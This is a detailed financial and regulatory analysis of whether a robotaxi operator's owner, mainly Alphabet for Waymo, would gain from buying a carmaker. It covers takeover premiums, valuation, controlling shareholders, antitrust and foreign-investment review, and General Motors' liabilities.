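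The number of robotaxis a year that would cover the premium is

rP/(mp)

where P is the premium, r the required return, m the supplier's margin and p the price of a car. In this example it comes to about 514,000. If each car lasts five years, that is enough to maintain a fleet of about 2.6 million, close to the three million that Morgan Stanley's analysts had in mind in 2017. Waymo needs about 13,600 cars in 2027.

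The result depends on the assumptions, but none of the plausible changes in this table brings it anywhere near Waymo's present needs.

| Change to the example | Robotaxis a year to cover the premium |
|---|---|
| No change | 514,000 |
| Premium of 20% | 343,000 |
| Margin of 8.2% | 439,000 |
| Margin of 5.4% | 667,000 |
| Required return of 10% | 643,000 |
| Savings start only after ten years | 1,110,000 |

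The two margins are actual results from the third quarter of 2026. General Motors' earnings before interest, tax and one-off items were 8.2% of revenue (郑, *通用汽车三季报*, 2026), and Ford's were 5.4% (金融界, *大宗商品成本逆风加码至 25 亿美元，福特汽车(F.US) Q3 核心利润仍逆势微升4%，上调全年指引下限*, 2026).

A required return of 8% may be too low. Waymo's $5 billion loan reportedly costs 5.25 percentage points more than the benchmark interest rate (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). If the benchmark is between 3% and 4%, Waymo's lenders earn 8.25% to 9.25%, and shareholders usually want a higher return than lenders because they take more risk. Alphabet can borrow at a much lower rate, but that doesn't make the robotaxi business less risky.

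### Whether the margin is really a saving

Even $140 million overstates the saving. If Waymo already ordered 50,000 cars a year from the carmaker, the carmaker's share price would already reflect its profit on them. After a purchase, Waymo would pay $140 million less and the carmaker would earn $140 million less, so Alphabet would be no better off. Alphabet would save money only on cars that Waymo would otherwise have bought from another company. The carmaker would also need tools and working capital to build those extra cars, and part of its 7% margin pays for them.

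The case for a purchase is stronger if the carmaker has idle factories. It has already paid for the buildings and much of the equipment, so each extra car might bring in 20% of its price, or $8,000, over the cost of parts and labour. At that rate, 180,000 extra cars a year would cover the premium. But a carmaker with idle factories would also be willing to offer a large customer a good price, so the technology company could get much of the benefit by negotiating, without buying the company.

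The premium in dollars is much lower for a smaller carmaker. The next table applies the same 30% premium, $2,800 saving and 8% return to the companies above.

| Carmaker | Premium | Robotaxis a year to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | $21.6 billion | 617,000 |
| Ford | $14.7 billion | 420,000 |
| Rivian | $5.4 billion | 154,000 |
| Stellantis | $4.5 billion | 129,000 |
| Nissan | $1.7 billion | 49,000 |
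| Lucid | $0.3 billion | 8,600 |

To recover Nissan's price through cheaper cars, a buyer would need about as many robotaxis a year as the example assumes. For Lucid, it would need fewer than Waymo plans to buy in 2027. If a purchase ever pays for itself this way, the carmaker will probably be small or badly struggling.

A carmaker that is losing money has no 7% margin for a buyer to save. Lucid spends more to build a car than it charges, so its new owner would pay more per car than Uber does now, at least until production grew. The low share prices also reflect shareholders' limited liability. If Nissan went bankrupt, its shareholders would lose at most their $5.7 billion, and its lenders would bear the rest of the loss. Alphabet would have the same legal protection, but it could hardly let the company that made its robotaxis fail, so it would probably keep covering the losses. Another loss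 like Nissan's in the year to March 2025 would cost Alphabet more than twice the premium.

### What earlier deployment would be worth

Getting cars sooner could be worth far more than getting them cheaply. Suppose a robotaxi earns $20,000 a year after running costs and wear (an illustrative figure, since no company publishes one). Putting that car in service a year earlier would be worth $20,000, about seven times the $2,800 saved on its price.

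If investors require a return of 8% a year, profits that arrive one year sooner are worth 8% more today. Waymo's $126 billion valuation is roughly what investors think its future profits are worth, so bringing all of them forward by a year would add about $10 billion. Bringing them forward by 21 months would add $18 billion, enough to cover the whole premium without any saving on the cars.

This seems to be the best financial argument for buying a carmaker. It works only if a shortage of cars is holding the business back, and so far it hasn't been. In August about nine in ten of Waymo's imported Ojais were not yet in service. If imports stopped, Waymo would be short of 11,200 cars in 2027, and having them a year earlier would be worth about $224 million at $20,000 a car. The $10 billion comes from a much larger business that investors expect in the 2030s, and a purchase would have to speed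 up that business to earn it.

A purchase brings cars sooner when a carmaker could build them but won't for a customer. It might want its factories for its own robotaxis, or refuse to stop making a profitable model to free up a production line. An owner could end that model, as Tesla is ending the Cybertruck, but would give up the model's profits. If the carmaker will supply the cars, an order brings them at least as soon, because there is no takeover to wait for.

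The carmaker would also need a vehicle that is nearly ready, because a change of owner wouldn't remove much of the engineering and testing. A large takeover often takes a year to complete. Even if the first robotaxis left the carmaker's factory on the day the deal closed, the buyer would save 21 months only if every other way of getting enough cars took at least 33 months.

### Buying cheap earnings with expensive shares

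Investors pay much more for a dollar of profit from a technology company than from a carmaker. Some people conclude that a technology company would gain just by buying a carmaker, because investors would start valuing the carmaker's profits at the higher rate.

Suppose the buyer earns $100 billion a year and trades at 25 times earnings, which makes it worth $2.5 trillion. The carmaker earns $8 billion and trades at 7.5 times earnings, which makes it worth $60 billion. Together they earn $108 billion, so at 25 times earnings the combined company would be worth $2.7 trillion. That is $200 billion more than the buyer alone, and the purchase cost $78 billion.

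The mistake is to assume that the combined company would still trade at 25 times earnings. A share price depends on how investors expect profits to change and how risky they think those profits are. If a company pays out all its profits, and they grow by a fraction g each year, a fair multiple of earnings is about

1/(r − g)

where r is the return investors require. At a required return of 10%, a multiple of 25 means that they expect profits to grow by 6% a year forever, and a multiple of 7.5 means that they expect profits to shrink by about 3% a year. The carmaker's $8 billion doesn't start growing because its owner also has a search engine.

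Without synergies, the combined company is worth $2.56 trillion before the buyer pays for the carmaker, or 23.7 times its earnings. This multiple is lower than the buyer's own because it averages the two businesses. Paying $78 billion in cash would reduce the company's value to $2.482 trillion and leave the buyer's shareholders $18 billion poorer.

The deal can still look good in the buyer's accounts. If the buyer paid with its own shares, it would issue about 3.1% more shares and get 8% more profit, so earnings per share would rise by 4.7%. But each share would be worth 0.7% less. American conglomerates of the 1960s, such as Ling-Temco-Vought, reported rising earnings per share partly by buying companies with lower price-earnings multiples than their own. Their share prices held up while investors took this for growth, then collapsed at the end of the decade.

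Tesla's shares trade at a far higher multiple than General Motors' because investors expect Tesla's robotaxis and robots to earn much larger profits. A technology company might persuade investors to value Ford the same way, but only by convincing them that it would turn Ford into a different business. The gain would then come from the new business, and the buyer would have to show that it needed to own Ford to build that business.

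A technology company might also believe that investors are too pessimistic about carmakers, but it could act on that belief by buying General Motors shares on the stock exchange, without paying a takeover premium or running factories. The belief has some support. General Motors expects $11.5 billion to $12.5 billion of free cash flow from its car business this year, about a sixth of its market value. Its board has approved buying back another $20 billion of shares, according to General Motors' *GM releases 2026 third-quarter results and updates full-year 2026 guidance* (2026), so the directors presumably think the price is attractive.

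### Do investors mark down companies with many businesses?

In *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value* (1995), Philip Berger and Eli Ofek estimated what each division of a diversified American company would be worth on its own, based on the values of single-business companies. From 1986 to 1991, diversified companies were worth 13% to 15% less than the sum of those estimates. The gap was smaller when the divisions were in related industries. Berger and Ofek attributed part of it to companies investing too much in weak divisions and using profits from good businesses to keep bad ones going.

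Later researchers doubted that diversification caused the discount. *Explaining the Diversification Discount* (José Campa and Simi Kedia, 2002) pointed out that companies often diversify because their original business is doing badly. After allowing for this, it found a smaller discount, and in some estimates a premium. *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?* (John Graham, Michael Lemmon and Jack Wolf, 2002) found that buyers tended to acquire companies that investors had already marked down, so a merged company could show a discount even when the merger did no harm. *Diversification Discount or Premium?* (Belén Villalonga, 2004) used data on companies' individual sites, which is more detailed than the divisions they report in their accounts, and found that diversified companies were worth more than comparable specialised ones.

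Graham and his colleagues' explanation fits the carmaker example closely. The combined company trades at 23.7 times earnings, so it looks cheap next to technology companies at 25, but combining the businesses has not destroyed any value. It would therefore be wrong to take 13% off Alphabet's value if it bought a carmaker.

Even a much smaller discount would matter, because the buyer is worth far more than the carmaker. For a company worth $2.5 trillion, a 1% loss is $25 billion, more than the whole premium. If running a carmaker distracted executives even slightly from search and AI, the loss could outweigh any savings on robotaxis. Berger and Ofek found that diversification does less harm when the businesses are related, as a robotaxi company and its supplier would be. But a company like Ford sells more than four million vehicles a year, so an order for 50,000 robotaxis would take up about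 1% of its production, and almost all of the acquired business would be ordinary carmaking.

### Returns on cars, software and data centres

Ford earned an adjusted return of 10.1% on its invested capital over the four quarters to September 2025, according to Quartr's *Ford Motor Company (F) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024 on average shareholders' equity of about $300 billion, a return of roughly 33%. The two measures differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. A carmaker needs presses and paint shops and has to develop new models every few years, while a search engine can serve another customer at almost no cost.

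A purchase would make Alphabet's finances much more like an industrial company's. Its operating profit was 31.8% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Hong reported. If it had owned Ford, which had revenue of $49.5 billion that quarter, the combined figure would have been about 24%. A business with low margins can still be worth buying at a low enough price, but Alphabet's results would depend much more on steel prices, tariffs and interest rates on car loans. Whiston expects higher commodity prices to cost Ford about $2.5 billion this year.

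The purchase has to be compared with what Alphabet would earn by investing the same $78 billion elsewhere, which may not match its past return. Alphabet is putting most of its new money into servers, networking equipment and data centres for AI. Its capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter, up from $24 billion a year before and more than its operating profit of $40.6 billion. At that rate, a $78 billion carmaker would cost as much as four and a half months of capital spending. Nobody knows yet what the data centres will earn over their lives, but revenue at Google's cloud business more than doubled in a year, while Ford's fell by 2%.

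Shareholders are already nervous. In late October, Alphabet lost $482 billion in market value in one day, almost ten times what Ford's shares are worth. Analysts blamed the fall on the search business, though Hong also describes it as a punishment for heavy spending. An executive who proposed buying a carmaker that week would have struggled to win support.

Alphabet could pay with shares and keep its cash for data centres, but a carmaker would still need money after the purchase. Ford expected to spend about $9 billion on plants, tools and equipment in 2025. It had $25.3 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, much of which it needs to keep in case of a recession. A carmaker can pay for its own investment in good years, but in bad ones it would need money from the same budget as the data centres.

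Apple has more cash to spare. It spends far less on data centres, and it spent about $90 billion buying back its own shares in its 2025 financial year, so it could pay for the carmaker in this example by suspending buybacks for less than a year. But Apple has no robotaxi business that could use the cars.

Alphabet has shown that it prefers to invest its robotaxi money in Waymo. It reportedly contributed $13 billion of the $16 billion that Waymo raised in February, more than twice Nissan's current market value. Waymo can spend that money on software, new cities and cars. Even at Morgan Stanley's estimate of $125,000 for a finished Ojai, the $18 billion premium alone would buy 144,000 robotaxis, 36 times as many as Waymo has today.

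## Which carmakers could be bought and who could block a sale

A technology company can afford most carmakers, but it needs a willing seller. At most large carmakers, a family, a government or a partner company has enough votes to block a sale.

The table omits Tesla, which already makes its own robotaxis, and the Chinese carmakers, whose cars American rules increasingly keep out of the United States. The holdings for BMW, the Asian carmakers, Renault and Lucid are approximate, and some may be a year or more out of date.

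| Carmaker | Largest holders of votes | What a robotaxi company would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | Ford family, 40% | American plants, and a cheaper electric range due in 2027 |
| General Motors | BlackRock, 8% | American plants and many electric models |
| Stellantis | Exor, about 24%; Peugeot family, 12%; French state bank, 10% | Spare capacity in America and Europe |
| Volkswagen | Porsche SE, 53%; Lower Saxony, 20%; Qatar, 17% | Electric models, including a robotaxi van, and a plant in Tennessee |
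| BMW | Stefan Quandt and Susanne Klatten, nearly half | A plant in South Carolina |
| Toyota | Group companies, banks and insurers | Enormous output and several American plants |
| Hyundai | Hyundai Mobis, about 22% | Electric cars built in Georgia |
| Nissan | Renault, 15% (it owns about 36% of the shares) | Underused plants in Tennessee and Mississippi |
| Renault | French state and Nissan, about 15% each | Small electric cars, but no American plants |
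| Subaru | Toyota, about 20% | A plant in Indiana |
| Rivian | Volkswagen, about 15%; Amazon, 11–12%; Global Oryx, 8% | Electric models, a driving system and a plant in Illinois |
| Lucid | Saudi Public Investment Fund, a majority | An electric robotaxi and a plant in Arizona |

### Families and governments with a veto

Ford's common stock, which the public owns, carries one vote a share. Henry Ford's descendants own the Class B stock, which carried 37.075 votes a share at this year's annual meeting, according to Ford (2026). The company recalculates that number every year so that the family has 40% of the votes, although Class B stock makes up 1.8% of the shares.

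A merger needs a majority of all the votes. If the family opposed it, holders of 83% of the common stock would have to vote in favour, and unvoted shares would count against the deal. Shareholders have often tried to end the two-class system. New York State's pension fund calculates that between 2016 and 2024 these proposals won an average of 83% of the votes cast by independent shareholders, but only 36% of all votes cast. If the family voted against every proposal, those figures imply that only about half of the common stock voted. More shareholders would vote on a takeover offer, but probably not enough to approve it without the family's support.

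The buyer would therefore have to persuade the family. Nearly all the Class B stock is in a voting trust, which votes the way the largest group of its members directs. The family's Class B stock is worth about $870 million at Ford's current share price. A 30% premium would add about $260 million, divided among many relatives, which isn't much for giving up control of a company with their name on it.

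Volkswagen is even harder to buy. According to Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025*, Porsche SE, the holding company of the Porsche and Piëch families, has 53.3% of the votes. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20.0%, Qatar has 17.0%, and other shareholders have 9.7%. Volkswagen's rules require more than 80% for the most important decisions, so Lower Saxony can block them on its own.

Buying Porsche SE's whole stake in Volkswagen wouldn't give the buyer full control. Workers' representatives fill half of the 20 seats on the supervisory board, and Lower Saxony can appoint two more. Porsche SE can't choose all the shareholders' representatives as long as the state has at least 15% of the ordinary shares, as Volkswagen's *46. Related party disclosures in accordance with IAS 24* (2026) explains. A special German law also requires two-thirds of the board to approve building or moving a plant, so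 a robotaxi company that wanted to reorganise Volkswagen's factories in this way would need support from workers' representatives.

BMW is simpler, because two members of the Quandt family own nearly half of it and have shown no interest in selling.

Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, may be less open to a buyer than it first appears, because three shareholders own about 30% of it. Simply Wall St, a financial data site, lists a 15.5% stake under an investment arm of Exor, the Agnelli family's holding company. It also lists 7.74% for the Peugeot family and 6.65% for Bpifrance, a French state bank.

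Their share of the votes is larger because Stellantis gives long-term shareholders extra votes. Stellantis (2026) reported 866.5 million special voting shares in January, almost exactly the number of ordinary shares the three own. AFM's *EPIC Bpifrance (Bpi Groupe)*, an entry in the Dutch financial regulator's register, also lists one special share for each ordinary share Bpifrance owns. If the other two have the same arrangement, the three have about 46% of the votes, and Exor alone has 24%.

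Exor might sell at the right price. In July 2025 it backed the sale of Iveco, an Italian truck maker it controlled, to India's Tata Motors. The French state would be harder to persuade. A technology company might do better to buy one Stellantis brand with a factory, much as PSA bought Opel from General Motors. Stellantis's plant in Belvidere, Illinois, has been idle since 2023, but the company plans to reopen it in 2027.

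Stellantis is also willing to work with robotaxi companies without being bought. In June it signed a non-binding agreement with Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving systems, to explore a robotaxi service (Vimal, 2026, *Stellantis, Wayve and Uber team up to develop global robotaxi services*).

### Cross-holdings in Japan and South Korea

Hyundai, whose Georgia plant could build cars for Waymo, is probably the carmaker Waymo's owner would most like to buy. But the Chung family runs the Hyundai group through a circle of shareholdings, although its direct stakes are small. Hyundai Mobis, a parts maker, owns about 22% of Hyundai Motor, which owns about a third of Kia, which owns about 17% of Mobis.

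A buyer could in principle gain influence over the rest of the group by taking over Mobis, but the family and the group companies would vote together against it. Investors can sometimes block the family's plans. In 2018, the American fund Elliott helped defeat a plan to reorganise the group. Forcing the family to sell control would be much harder.

Toyota also has friendly shareholders, including parts makers in its group, banks and insurers. The group has been reorganising some of these holdings through a buyout of Toyota Industries, announced in 2025. Even without these friendly shareholders, Toyota would be hard to buy because it is worth more than Ford and General Motors combined.

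Subaru is a more realistic size and has a plant in Indiana that can make more than 300,000 cars a year. It is also one of the cheapest carmakers once you subtract its cash. But Toyota owns about a fifth of Subaru and supplies much of its electric technology, so a buyer would need Toyota's cooperation. Waymo's existing partnership with Toyota helps, but Toyota has little reason to let a customer acquire its own source of cars.

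Nissan would give a buyer the most for its money. Renault owns about 36% of the shares, but since 2023 the two companies have limited their votes in each other to 15%. A French trust holds the rest of Renault's stake and votes it neutrally. At Nissan's current market value, the whole stake is worth about $2 billion. Renault has been willing to reduce it, though Nissan has the right to make the first offer. Japanese law would also require anyone buying the whole stake to make an offer to the other shareholders.

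Young Liu, chairman of the technology manufacturer Foxconn, said in February 2025 that his company would consider buying Renault's shares in Nissan if a partnership with Nissan required it. That month, Nissan ended merger talks with Honda after Honda proposed making Nissan a subsidiary. If Nissan's board wouldn't accept control by another Japanese carmaker, it probably wouldn't welcome control by Alphabet, but two more years of losses could change its mind.

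### General Motors, Rivian and Lucid

General Motors has one class of shares and no controlling owner. BlackRock holds 8.3% and State Street 5.2%, mostly for investors in their funds. Directors and executives together own less than half a percent. A buyer that offered a high enough premium could win the shareholder vote without having to persuade a family or government. The board would probably want a high price, since it is already buying back shares.

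Rivian (2026) reported in April that Amazon held 12.9% of its ordinary shares, Volkswagen held 11.7%, and Global Oryx, an investment company linked to the Saudi-founded group Abdul Latif Jameel, held 9.0%. Volkswagen received another 62.9 million shares on April 30, which raised its stake to 15.9% (Volkswagen's *Schedule 13G/A*, 2026). In July, Rivian offered investors 75 million new shares at $15.50 each (Rivian's *Prospectus Supplement*, 2026).

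If none of the three bought shares in that offering, Volkswagen now has about 15%, Amazon between 11% and 12%, and Global Oryx about 8%. These are estimates, partly because Amazon last filed its own report in 2022 and Global Oryx in 2021. If all three opposed a merger, the buyer would need about 77% of the remaining votes. If only Volkswagen opposed it, the buyer would need 59% of the remaining votes.

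Rivian's founder, RJ Scaringe, can't stop a sale by himself. His ten-vote shares carried only 3% of the total votes and were due to convert into ordinary shares last month, five years after Rivian went public. The board would be a bigger obstacle to a hostile buyer, because shareholders elect only some of the directors each year and replacing a majority would take two annual meetings.

Rivian has plenty of what a robotaxi company needs, including spare factory capacity. After its latest expansion, its plant can make roughly 200,000 vehicles a year, nearly five times as many as the company delivered in 2025. *Uber is betting $1.25 billion on Rivian to build a fleet* (Chapman, 2026) reported that Rivian has also started work on a $5 billion plant in Georgia. John Krafcik, who ran Waymo until 2021, is on Rivian's board.

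But Rivian has made promises to several other companies:

- Volkswagen owns half of a joint venture that develops software and electronics for both companies' future electric cars.
- Amazon brought in $900 million of Rivian's revenue in 2025, mainly by buying delivery vans. Rivian must pay Amazon fees when it sells vans to other customers until the end of 2033.
- Uber has exclusive rights to offer the planned R2 robotaxis. If Alphabet bought Rivian, it would own a carmaker committed to supplying robotaxis to another company's app.
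- The American government has agreed to lend up to $4.5 billion for the Georgia plant. Rivian expects to draw on the loan by early 2027, according to Rivian's first-quarter results, and the government would probably want a say in any change of owner.

Lucid's sale would depend almost entirely on Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which has a majority of the votes. If the fund wanted to sell, Lucid would be the easiest of these companies to buy, because a buyer would have only one seller to negotiate with and Lucid's market value is only $1 billion. But the fund invested partly because Saudi Arabia wants a car industry, and Lucid has been building a factory there. A buyer would probably have to promise to finish and use the factory, which wouldn't help an American robotaxi fleet.

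### Winning over the board and shareholders

A buyer normally starts with a private offer to the carmaker's board. Ford, General Motors, Rivian and Lucid are all Delaware companies, so the board must approve a merger agreement before shareholders vote on it. If the board refuses, the buyer can offer to buy shares directly from shareholders. The board can respond with a "poison pill", which lets every other shareholder buy new shares at a discount once the buyer's stake passes a set limit.

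If a carmaker's board rejects an offer, the buyer can try to replace the directors, but a hostile takeover makes less sense for a robotaxi company than for most buyers. The company wants engineers and plant managers who know how to build cars, and many of them might leave. A takeover fight would also use up months in which a supplier could be preparing a vehicle. So the realistic targets are carmakers whose boards would agree to sell.

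### How American merger review would work

Once the two sides agree, they notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and wait 30 days. If either agency has concerns, it can ask for more documents, and the review then often takes about a year. To stop the deal, the agency has to persuade a court that the purchase may substantially reduce competition.

A carmaker and a robotaxi company don't compete much, so the agencies would mainly look at whether the combined company could harm other robotaxi companies by refusing to sell them cars. Suppose Alphabet bought a carmaker that supplied Uber. If Alphabet refused to sell Uber a car, it would lose the carmaker's profit on it, $2,800 in the earlier example, but Waymo would gain some of Uber's passengers.

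Let x be the share of these cars that Uber couldn't replace, and d the share of the lost business that would go to Waymo. If each robotaxi earned $20,000 a year for five years, refusing to sell would pay when

x × d × $100,000 > $2,800

If half of the lost business went to Waymo, refusing to supply Uber would be profitable once about 6% or more of the cars went unreplaced. The combined company would therefore nearly always have a reason to refuse. Whether refusing would work depends on how easily Uber could find other cars.

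The buyer would reply that robotaxi companies need only a tiny share of the world's cars, so Uber should be able to find another supplier. The 13,600 cars that Waymo may buy in 2027 are less than 0.1% of the roughly 16 million new vehicles sold in the United States each year. This is a good argument over five or ten years, but the small numbers also mean that the carmaker would lose little by giving up sales to robotaxi companies.

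The answer is weaker over two or three years. Few carmakers offer the backup brakes and steering that a computer can control, which a robotaxi needs, and preparing a new car can take years, as it has at Hyundai. An agency could argue that the relevant market is cars ready for a driving system, which is much smaller than the market for all cars.

Small carmakers can be difficult targets because a buyer's competitors may depend on their cars. Lucid has agreed to supply Uber with at least 35,000 robotaxis, and Bolt, a European ride-hailing company, plans to run at least 25,000 more (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*). If Alphabet bought Lucid, it would control cars that both companies are counting on. Ford and General Motors have no publicly known robotaxi orders of that size from Waymo's competitors. A buyer could probably satisfy antitrust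 agencies by promising to honour existing contracts, but then those cars wouldn't be available for its own fleet.

The agencies would also consider whether Alphabet, after buying Ford, might refuse to supply Waymo's driving system to Toyota or Hyundai. A refusal would do little harm today, because Waymo runs its own service and other carmakers can get driving systems from Nvidia, Wayve or Mobileye. Carmakers that already work with Waymo might worry more that Ford would see their confidential plans, but Waymo could keep that information separate.

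Nvidia would have the hardest time getting a purchase approved. If it bought a carmaker, it could withhold chips and software from all the others, which is a more serious concern than a shortage of robotaxis. In December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a British chip designer whose technology many of Nvidia's competitors use. The commission argued that the deal would harm competition in several markets, including chips for driver-assistance systems. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

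Judges have found that Alphabet illegally monopolised search and parts of online advertising. The Justice Department still cleared Alphabet's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a security company, in 2025. A carmaker is further from Alphabet's main business than Wiz was, so the rulings probably wouldn't be enough to stop it from buying one.

### Reviews in Europe and China

The European Commission reviews a merger if the companies' combined worldwide revenue exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in revenue in the European Union. A second test has lower limits. Ford, all the European carmakers and General Motors' larger rivals in Europe would easily qualify. The first stage takes 25 working days, and a full investigation adds at least 90.

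Lucid probably sells too little in Europe to qualify. Rivian sells mainly in the United States and Canada, but Volkswagen pays it large sums for software. If those payments counted as German revenue, Rivian might qualify without selling many cars in Germany.

Since 2023 the Commission has also checked whether money from governments outside the EU gives a buyer an unfair advantage. The companies must notify the Commission of a deal if the target has at least €500 million of revenue in the EU and the companies together received more than €50 million from those governments over three years. Tax breaks and sales to public bodies can count, so most large American companies would have to file. The rule is a bigger obstacle for buyers with state backing. In 2025 the Commission let Abu Dhabi's ADNOC buy Covestro, a German chemicals maker, only after ADNOC agreed to give up an unlimited state guarantee.

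China's State Administration for Market Regulation can review a deal between two foreign companies if both have enough revenue in China. General Motors, Ford, Volkswagen, BMW, Toyota and Nissan have joint ventures there. Apple has a large business in China, and Alphabet and Amazon earn money from Chinese companies that advertise and sell abroad.

China can end a deal by not approving it in time. In 2018 Qualcomm, an American chip company, abandoned its $44 billion purchase of NXP, a Dutch company that makes chips for cars, because China was the only required regulator that hadn't approved it by the deadline. Qualcomm had to pay NXP a $2 billion termination fee. China and the United States were in a trade dispute at the time. A buyer of General Motors would face the same risk today.

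China can also revisit a deal years later. In September 2025, its regulator found that Nvidia had broken the conditions of its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a network equipment maker. Lucid and Rivian don't sell cars in China, so a company buying either one could probably avoid China's review.

### National-security screening

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, so it would have no say if Alphabet or Amazon bought General Motors. It could stop a Chinese buyer such as Baidu, which would also face the 15% limit on Chinese ownership that FutureSearch describes in S. 4429.

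In Japan, a foreign investor, such as an American company, must usually notify the government before buying even 1% of a listed company in a sensitive industry. The government rarely blocks investments outright, though in 2008 it stopped a British fund from raising its stake in J-Power, an electricity company, from 9.9% to 20%. More often, officials raise concerns privately and the buyer changes its plans or gives up. Nissan employs so many people in Japan that the government would get involved in its sale.

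France screens foreign purchases in industries it considers important to security, including artificial intelligence, batteries and chips. It interprets security broadly. In January 2021 the finance minister opposed a Canadian company's offer for the supermarket chain Carrefour because of food security, and the buyer gave up within days. The state also owns shares in Renault and Stellantis, so it would vote on a sale of either company as well as decide whether to authorise it.

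In 2023 Italy used its screening law, known as the "golden power", to limit the influence of China's Sinochem over the tyre maker Pirelli, though Sinochem already owned 37% of it. The government was concerned about Pirelli's tyre sensors, which collect data from cars. An American buyer would seem less threatening, but a robotaxi collects far more data than a tyre, so Italy could demand similar limits before letting anyone buy Stellantis.

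### What governments can demand

Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel shows how much a government can get from a buyer without stopping the deal. The Japanese company agreed to pay about $14 billion in December 2023. U.S. Steel's shareholders approved the sale by a huge majority, but the steelworkers' union and both main presidential candidates opposed it. President Biden blocked it in January 2025 on national-security grounds.

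President Trump allowed the sale five months later, with conditions. Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028, keep the headquarters in Pittsburgh and have a mostly American board. It also gave the government a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad or closing certain plants.

The government soon used its new power. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, but keep paying the workers. The Trump administration objected, and the company reversed its decision within weeks.

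The president could legally block Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel because the buyer was foreign. He wouldn't have the same power over Alphabet, which is American, but the government could still pressure an American buyer through merger review, tariffs, federal contracts and safety rules. Domestic companies can't assume the government won't intervene. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in Intel, an American chip maker.

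Such conditions would be especially awkward for a robotaxi company, because a promise to keep every plant and job could stop it from ending other models to make room for robotaxis. Robotaxis could also take work from taxi and delivery drivers, so unions in two industries might oppose the purchase. Buying a plant that has already closed would be much easier to defend, because it would create jobs.

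### Which carmakers are left

| Obstacle | Carmakers it probably rules out | Carmakers it makes harder to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Large shareholders | Ford, Volkswagen, BMW, Toyota, Hyundai | Stellantis, Subaru, Rivian, Lucid |
| American merger review | None for most buyers | Lucid and Rivian for Alphabet; all of them for Nvidia |
| European and Chinese review | None | General Motors, Stellantis, Nissan |
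| Foreign-investment screening and politics | Renault, and Stellantis as a whole | Nissan, Subaru, General Motors |

General Motors, Rivian and Lucid are the most realistic targets. Nissan and Subaru are possible if their boards and the Japanese government agree, and Stellantis might sell a brand and a factory. Hyundai and Toyota would suit Waymo best. They are not among these targets, but both already work with Waymo.

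A buyer of General Motors would spend most of its effort on ordinary carmaking. Lucid would be cheap to buy and already makes a robotaxi, but its cars are expensive and it loses money on them. Rivian is the best fit of the three because it has a smaller electric SUV, an American plant with room to grow and no controlling owner.

Amazon is in the best position to buy Rivian because it has a large stake, a seat on the board and years of experience as Rivian's biggest van customer. But Amazon already has Zoox, which makes its own vehicle, so it has less use for Rivian's cars than Alphabet does. Alphabet would have to buy out or work around Amazon, Volkswagen and Uber to get the cars.

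## Running the carmaker after the purchase

General Motors is the only large, profitable carmaker among the realistic targets, so it is a useful example of what a technology company would take over. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025, lists 11 assembly plants in the United States and about 155,000 employees worldwide, roughly four-fifths as many as Alphabet has. General Motors sold 3.8 million vehicles that year, not counting those made by its joint ventures. Waymo's needs for 2027 would add less than half a percent to that total.

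### What a buyer of General Motors would take on

| Obligation | Size at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Union workforce | About 47,000 hourly workers in the United States |
| Dealers | 4,566 in North America and 6,276 elsewhere |
| Warranty and recall repairs | $13.6 billion set aside |
| Pensions | $51.3 billion promised, $47.7 billion in the funds |
| Retirees' health care and similar benefits | $4.4 billion promised, nothing in a fund |
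| Captive finance arm | $114 billion of debt |

Nearly all of General Motors' hourly workers belong to unions, mostly the United Auto Workers. The company warns investors that its union contracts make it harder to close plants or cut labour costs when sales fall. In late 2018 it announced plans to end production at Lordstown and several other plants. Partly over the closures, the union went on strike for 40 days the next autumn, and the strike cost the company about $3.6 billion. General Motors still closed Lordstown, but it agreed to keep a plant in Detroit open. The current contract runs until April 2028, so a new owner would soon have to negotiate the next one.

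The dealers are independent businesses protected by state franchise laws. These laws can override a carmaker's contracts, limit its reasons for dropping a dealer and, in most states, stop it from selling new cars directly to the public in competition with its dealers. The laws probably wouldn't hinder robotaxis, since General Motors already sells some vehicles directly to fleet customers. But dealers earn money by selling and repairing private cars, so they would have good reason to lobby against an owner that wanted people to stop buying cars.

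Warranty repairs are a bigger cost than pensions. General Motors recorded $7.9 billion of warranty expense in 2025, or about $2,070 for each vehicle it sold. Over $3 billion of this was for cars from earlier years that needed more work than expected. A robotaxi company already repairs its own fleet, but after the purchase it would also be responsible for millions of cars it doesn't operate.

General Motors' pension funds are only $3.6 billion short, and the company paid $201 million into them in 2025. In January, Ford expected a pension shortfall of $0.2 billion and $4.4 billion of unfunded retiree benefits. Both companies used to have much larger deficits. The remaining risk comes from the size of the funds. If General Motors' pension investments fell by 5% while its pension obligations stayed the same, the shortfall would grow by $2.4 billion.

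GM Financial, General Motors' finance arm, had $35 billion of debt due in 2026 alone. As at Ford Credit, its loans and leased cars should bring in enough to repay its debt. It also earned about a fifth of the profit that General Motors' divisions made before one-off charges, so a buyer might want to keep it.

General Motors sells most of its vehicles to private buyers. Fleet customers, including rental companies and governments, took 17.7% of the vehicles that it and its joint ventures sold in 2025. Its highest margins come from large petrol pickups and SUVs, which help pay for its electric cars and self-driving technology. A robotaxi company that bought General Motors would therefore depend on selling pickups. It could convert a pickup production line to robotaxis, but it would lose some of the carmaker's highest-margin sales.

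### What the buyer could sell or close

The finance arm would be the easiest part to sell. General Motors sold control of its previous one, GMAC, in 2006. Four years later it paid $3.5 billion for another lender, AmeriCredit, now GM Financial, because it again wanted its own source of customer loans. A buyer that planned to keep selling cars to the public might also decide that it wants its own lender.

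A buyer could also pay insurers to take over some of the pensions. General Motors did this in 2024 for a group of American salaried retirees, using $699 million that its pension fund had already set aside.

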